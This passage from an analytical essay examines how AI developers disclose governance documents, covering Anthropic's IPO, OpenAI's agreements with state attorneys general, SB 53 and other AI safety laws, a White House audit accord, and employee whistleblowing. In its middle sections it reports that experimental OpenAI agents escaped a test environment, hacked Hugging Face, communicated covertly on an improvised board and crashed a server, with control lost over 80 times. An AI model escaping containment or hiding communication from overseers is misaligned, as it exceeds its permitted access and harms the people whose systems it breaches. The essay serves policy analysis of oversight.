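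If a briefing causes the share price to fall by at least a quarter, the people selling shares lose a lot of money. But the fall may mean that buyers had been too optimistic when they knew less. In that case, learning the figures in the briefing kept them from overpaying, and the company lost only the advantage it had while buyers didn't know them.

Investor demand recovered before the sale. Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its earlier range of $70 to $78, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic closes first day at $97.17 after record $1.5 trillion IPO*. The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that investors ordered about six times as many shares as were available. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from the offering and $26 billion more in a private sale. The shares closed at $97.17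 on 19 November, their first day of trading. They later fell below $83, but by early December they were 45% above that price.

Investors accepted the company's losses, the founders' control and a trust that elects most of the directors, even though the market was poor. On the day of the listing, the S&P 500 fell for a sixth straight session, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* describes investors as beginning to sour on AI shares. A general rise in share prices therefore cannot explain the listing's result.

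One listing is still weak evidence of what disclosing governance costs a developer. Anthropic published its trust agreement together with news of very fast growth, and nobody can tell how much more investors would have paid for the same business without the trust. Investors who disliked the arrangement could decline to buy, and Anthropic had enough orders without them. Investors also expect every listed company to publish its bylaws. They might react differently to a private developer that released its bylaws voluntarily while negotiating with one large investor.

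The share price may also change for reasons unrelated to disclosure. The 12 largest US listings since 2008 all fell below their first traded price within a year, according to Head Topics, and PitchBook, a research firm, expects 2027 to be the weakest year in its forecast for Anthropic. Neither the early rise in the shares nor a fall as insiders become free to sell would be evidence for or against openness.

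OpenAI's experience in the same months suggests that secrecy does not guarantee investors' confidence. Its accounts were still private, but it reduced both the size of its latest funding round and its target valuation, according to Hindustan Times. It was also losing more money than Anthropic on lower revenue, so comparing the two companies is not a fair test of how disclosure affects investors' confidence.

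### Cheap and costly documents

Bylaws, trust agreements and conflict-of-interest policies take little work to publish because they already exist in final form and seldom need redaction. Nothing in the European studies suggests that publishing them helps a competitor. The main remaining risk is that a reader may find a broken rule and sue or complain. That can be expensive for the developer, but letting readers find and challenge violations is one of the purposes of publishing rules.

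Publishing annual accounts does more harm, and how much depends on the developer. The European evidence suggests that a small developer with one profitable product and little cash has good reason to worry. OpenAI has less reason, given its size and how much about its finances has already leaked. Delaying publication would reduce the harm further, because last year's cash balance is less useful to a competitor than this month's. California already gives its larger charities nine months to make their audited accounts available.

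Publishing supply contracts and investment agreements in full could weaken a developer's bargaining position, because the next supplier or investor would see its current prices and terms. Anthropic's redacted exhibits are a workable compromise, but the revenue targets it removed are among the facts outsiders most need to judge the pressure on its directors.

The drawbacks of publication are greatest for minutes and internal reviews. Opponents can use them in lawsuits, people may speak less freely if they expect publication, and careful redaction could remove most of what makes the documents useful. A list of the board's decisions, with dates and the names of directors who recused themselves, would avoid most of these problems. A 2019 list would have shown whether OpenAI's directors ever voted on the letter of intent to Rain, and whether Altman took part.

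## Whether overseers can do without publication

An investigator looking for evidence that a developer broke a rule would start with meeting minutes and internal reviews, the documents that are riskiest to publish. Under tiered disclosure, developers would give these documents to overseers instead of publishing them, but outsiders would then need a way to tell whether the overseers had read them and acted on them.

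By December 2026, several bodies could see more of AI developers' affairs than the public could, including two state attorneys general, the safety committee of OpenAI's foundation, the authorities that enforce new AI safety laws, and the outside auditors that six companies had promised to hire. Employees often see more than any of these bodies and can sometimes report what they see. Stockholders can also demand some records, but a company can make them keep the contents confidential.

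### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review of it on 9 October 2024. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". She hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, and worked with Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. After both pressed OpenAI, it announced in 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

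This is the clearest case of overseers changing an AI developer's plans after inspecting documents the public had not seen. But the Not for Private Gain coalition and others were campaigning openly against the same plan, so the change cannot be credited to private inspection alone.

Bonta's conditions are in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a six-page agreement dated 27 October 2025 and available to the public on his office's website. The foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them, as long as it holds a special class of shares that only its own board can give up. Most of the directors must be independent, although the company's board decides who qualifies. Within a year, at least one foundation director besides the chair of the safety committee had to serve only on the foundation's board.

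The Safety and Security Committee is part of the foundation rather than the company. It can order safeguards or stop the release of a model, even one that is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board and committee meetings and receives the same papers as its directors. When the company's directors decide a safety or security question, they may consider only the mission, not investors' returns.

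The conditions on notice give Bonta a chance to step in before a change takes effect. The foundation must write to him at least 21 days before it consents to any of the following:

- a change of control at the company
- a change in the company's mission
- a cut in the foundation's own power to appoint directors
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

The notice must contain all the material facts, and Bonta can hire experts to check it at the foundation's expense. The foundation must also warn him before any material change to the safety committee's authority. His office can meet senior company staff every quarter and a committee of foundation directors twice a year. Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court. Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring only on the condition that OpenAI had left out no material facts, so if he later found that it had hidden one, he could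 argue that the condition was not met.

The public gets much less. The company must publish OpenAI's charter, which was already on its website, and report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. OpenAI must have "robust" conflict-of-interest policies, but the memorandum does not require it to publish them or even to send them to Bonta. He receives the contract that gives the safety committee the right to approve the company's safety decisions, but the memorandum does not require OpenAI to publish that contract or the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's powers.

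### The first year

Membership of the two boards is public, so outsiders could follow one condition as its deadline approached. In a September 2026 update, Not For Private Gain (2026) criticized OpenAI for not having named a second foundation-only director ten months after the restructuring. On 9 September, less than two months before the deadline, the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Bonta's text calls for a "current" foundation director, which could have meant taking a sitting director off the company's board. Delaware's version just requires that two directors serve only on the foundation's board, so appointing Christiano satisfied it.

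In October 2026, critics of the deal graded its first year on a website called *OpenAI Report Card*. They had written to Bonta that May to warn that the board structure lacked sufficient safeguards for independent oversight. They accept that Christiano's appointment met the minimum requirement but dispute that it met the intent, because nine of the foundation's eleven directors still sit on the company's board.

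The report card also lists business ties. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held stock. Taylor, the board's chair, runs Sierra, a software company that is one of OpenAI's partners. The memorandum's promise of robust conflict policies was in force by then, so a rule should have covered each case. Outsiders cannot read these rules or find out whether the directors followed them. Bonta could ask, but the memorandum does not oblige him to report the answer.

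The memorandum requires the company to supply whatever people and resources the foundation reasonably requires for its mission, but it doesn't mention staff for the foundation's safety committee. The critics overstate this in their report card, which describes the memorandum as requiring the foundation to staff and resource the committee properly. If the company and the foundation disagree about what is required, the foundation's board decides, but most of its members would be deciding against a company they also direct. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had anyone overseeing the company full-time.

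Kolter testified in Musk's case that the safety committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said the company had not pushed back. His testimony is good evidence that the committee has real influence, but the public has it only because Musk sued and a lawyer asked. Nobody outside the company knows which models the committee delayed, for how long or why.

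Its part in OpenAI's most serious known safety failure is even less clear. In July 2026 experimental OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. There had been warnings. Not For Private Gain's account, which draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, includes these:

- From 12 May, AI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another exchanged messages on an improvised board.
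- On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that stopping it "was not required".
- On 4 July, agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.

The committee's remit covers the development of models as well as their release, so it included these decisions. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation, but not whether anyone told it about the warnings. That would show whether the committee judged badly by knowingly letting the tests go on or was never told because of a failure of internal reporting. Bonta can ask in a quarterly meeting, while everyone else has to wait for OpenAI to volunteer an answer.

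OpenAI has said little about the foundation's independence. LAist reported that the company did not respond when the news site CalMatters asked for details of the safeguards at the time of the deal. OpenAI has answered criticism of its safety record more fully, mainly after California took it to court.

### California's subpoenas and lawsuit

Bonta promised in 2025 to keep "a close eye" on OpenAI, as Not For Private Gain recorded at the time. A year later he was using tools well beyond those in the memorandum. He opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026, served a subpoena at the end of that month, and sued on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI.

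The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of thwarting the investigation. It alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI did tell the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing.

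These are allegations, and subpoenaed companies often argue at length about how much they must hand over. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

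If Bonta's account is right, even a legal power of inspection works slowly against a company that resists. He had regular meetings, an agreement that promised him timely information, and the power to subpoena, and he still went to court to get what he wanted. The public learned the figure of 80 through the suit. Readers can learn little about how dangerous the incidents were from a count with no dates or details, but the count was far higher than the handful of cases that had made the news.

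Bonta sued the foundation as well as the company. The complaint's caption cites California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, which apply to any business, rather than his powers over charities. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them, a demand that readers of a published document could not make.

Other investigators have sought documents. *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that a coalition of states subpoenaed OpenAI in June for documents on subjects ranging from advertising to company policies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, made similar demands of OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, according to the report card. The material investigators collect normally stays private unless a case reaches court or ends in a public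 settlement.

### What the AI safety laws cover

California has also passed a law written for AI developers, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *U.S. AI Law*, 2026). New York has the RAISE Act, and Illinois has its own law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three laws concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In Europe, a developer can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that it complies with the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

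| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer publishes | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | A safety framework | Summaries of its framework and model reports, where the public needs them to assess or reduce serious risks |
| What goes to the authority only | Summaries of the risks from models in internal use; incident reports | Incident reports | The full framework and model reports; incident reports |
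| Time allowed to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
| When fines become possible | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |

SB 53 puts tiered disclosure into practice. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. It may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. The attorney general can ask for the original, which discourages companies from blacking out passages just because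 they are embarrassing.

The summaries of internal risk go to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. SB 53 exempts them from the state's records law, so a reporter cannot obtain one through a public records request.

Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the first serious incident, the attack on Hugging Face, and that the law's sponsor, Scott Wiener, called this narrowness a mistake. As passed in 2025, SB 53 generally counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured, so an agent's theft of passwords and copying of private code do not qualify. This helps explain why Bonta's lawsuit relies on older laws.

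In February 2026 The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own published framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the critics had misread an ambiguous passage. The dispute was possible only because the framework was public. A watchdog with no access to OpenAI could compare the company's promise with its conduct and report the discrepancy to the attorney general, who alone can enforce SB 53.

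Making a published promise legally enforceable can also weaken it. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, written to comply with SB 53 and the EU code. Not For Private Gain compared it with the older one and found it narrower in several places. Under the old framework, OpenAI works with outside parties to test its models and safeguards, while under the new one it "may solicit and obtain input". The new framework also mostly excludes models in internal use, which the old one covers. OpenAI can be fined for breaking the new framework, which gives its lawyers a reason to promise less.

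Enforcement in Europe has barely begun. The European Commission's AI Office could read signatories' full frameworks from the start, but it could not fine developers until 2 August 2026. The reports it receives are confidential.

These laws do not cover most of the documents WIRED requested. SB 53 requires a developer to describe the internal governance it uses to carry out its safety framework, which might reveal who approves a release. It does not require bylaws, conflict-of-interest policies, financial accounts or records of dealings with insiders. The EU code likewise focuses on models and their risks. A state official who read everything OpenAI files under SB 53 could learn a good deal about its tests but not who owned the Startup Fund.

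California may go further. Governor Gavin Newsom's administration published recommendations on 18 November that include safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers, according to Varona (2026) in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had asked Newsom for stricter rules, including independent audits. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call the law a first step. They want the state to improve its ability to evaluate models and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

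### The White House accord and its auditors

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly independent audits of large developers. Lawmakers dropped this requirement during a summer of industry lobbying. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, blames the lobbying for weakening the law. A year later, on 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI's parent SpaceX promised independent audits in a one-page accord with President Trump, who called it "morally binding".

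National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes four layers of oversight that each company sets up: controls to monitor its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess them, and an independent committee of directors to make sure the company fixes the problems the others find. The accord imposes no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that Trump described the approach as corporate "self-policing".

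The accord gave no dates, so the government's AI task force agreed on some with the companies in early December. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the committee of directors meet by then to review compliance, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

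Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no set date for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who reports in 2028.

The public has no right to see the results, because the accord does not require anyone to publish audit reports. According to National Law Review, people may have to rely on the companies' own word that their systems passed. Nobody has to send the reports to the government either. A company can choose to publish, and OpenAI did release outside reports on the Hugging Face attack, but a company that decides case by case can withhold unfavorable reports.

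It is also unclear who may do the audits. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, observes that the accord does not say what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. She runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits, so she has an interest in strict rules about who is qualified, but her complaint is fair. One company could hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review, another could give full access to a firm with no ties to it, and both would have kept the promise. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial ties and state what they left out.

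Financial auditing shows how much of this is possible. Companies also choose and pay the accountants who check their books, but an audit firm for a listed company must register with a national oversight board, follow its standards on independence, and give an opinion that the company has to publish. Investors can see who signed, which standard the auditor used, and whether the accounts passed, but not the working papers. Five of the six signatories, all except OpenAI, already publish an opinion of this kind about their finances, but the accord doesn't call for a comparable one about safety.

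Safety auditors will have a harder job than accountants because the methods are new. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that METR has told Congress many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models under test. An auditor therefore has to judge the monitoring system as well as the model, and will need the developer's staff to explain how both work.

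The task force itself may learn more than the accord requires. In October it told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It also has to produce a report on AI's risks and opportunities. But the accord gives it no power to punish a company that stays silent.

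### Employees who report problems

Employees are the only group that does not have to ask for internal documents, since they write many of them. OpenAI abandoned its restrictive exit agreements in 2024 only after former staff talked to a reporter. How safely employees can disclose information depends on whom they tell.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may take a concern to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who can investigate it. They need reasonable grounds to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it has broken SB 53. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and brief its directors every quarter.

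The protection has two large gaps for governance. It does not cover an employee who tells a reporter or an outside safety evaluator, and it does little for a finance employee who discovers that an executive failed to declare an interest in a supplier. That person would have to rely on more general laws. Staff of listed companies, now including Anthropic's, have federal protection if they report fraud against shareholders. OpenAI's employees have narrower federal protection, mainly for reports to the SEC, and California's general protection for people who report lawbreaking to the authorities or their superiors.

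An employee also needs to know what the company's own rules allow. OpenAI had no whistleblower policy when it filed its tax return for 2022, but published one in October 2024, a few months after the row over its exit agreements. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, found that only OpenAI had published its policy in full, out of seven developers that included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. SB 53 has since required large developers to have an internal channel, but not to show the public how it works. Nobody has pointed to any harm to OpenAI from publishing its policy.

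Even a good written policy may not settle a dispute. On 1 October 2026, two days after the accord, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Koch and colleagues (2026) set out both accounts in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", and later repeated the charge without giving further evidence.

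The researchers deny this, writing that they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond "the mandates of our jobs". Korbak had been a contact for one of the independent evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had worked with executives and the board on an agreement between companies to keep AI reasoning understandable. He says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email, which a fault in OpenAI's systems had made accessible to her, and reported it within minutes.

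Koch and colleagues, who support whistleblowers professionally, side with the researchers, but their evidence doesn't settle who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can talk to an evaluator as part of the job and still break a rule about what to send and how. To judge, a reader would need to see the procedure that OpenAI says the researchers broke and a record of what they shared. OpenAI has a fair reason to withhold the record if it contains sensitive material, but it is harder to see what harm publishing the procedure would do.

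Even if the researchers are entirely right, SB 53 may not help them, because its list of people an employee may tell does not include outside evaluators. Six developers are about to bring in auditors who will depend on frank conversations with staff. An employee who has read about these dismissals may decide to answer only what the auditor asks, or to send every question to the legal department. Altman said in September that giving evaluators "employee-like access" was "a great idea", but a written promise that staff could speak to evaluators would improve it.

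### When the papers and the findings are both secret

Outsiders cannot tell a careful overseer from an idle one if neither publishes anything. If the attorney general's office said nothing about OpenAI's conflicts of interest for a year, outsiders would not know whether it had read the declarations and found them in order, quietly made OpenAI fix a problem, or never asked for the declarations.

This matters more when the overseer has interests of its own. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and the developer pays the safety auditor. Even an elected attorney general faces some such pressure. The first condition in Bonta's memorandum is that OpenAI keep its headquarters in California. AI companies based in the state raised $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI,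 alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta still sued OpenAI, which is good evidence that the money did not keep him quiet, but the public can credit him for this only because lawsuits are public.

Defenders of confidential oversight can reply, with good reason, that a secret inspection with legal force achieves more than publication without legal force. When OpenAI publicly dropped "safely" from its mission, nothing followed. The two attorneys general, working largely in private, kept the nonprofit in control of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A developer may also tell an official things it would never publish, as OpenAI seems to have done with its count of lost agents.

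This reply is convincing for the most sensitive documents, such as a description of a weakness that an official could order OpenAI to repair. It is much less convincing for bylaws and conflict-of-interest policies, because publishing them would let thousands of other readers point out what an official misses.

Overseers can also publish facts about their own work without releasing the papers behind it. Under SB 53, from 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report every year on the incidents developers have disclosed to it, and the attorney general must do the same for warnings from employees, both in anonymous and combined form. These totals will show whether anyone is using the reporting channels, though they won't identify a careless company. OpenAI's safety committee could similarly publish the number of models it delayed in the company's annual report, with dates and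 a sentence of explanation for each, since Kolter has already described two of the delays in court.
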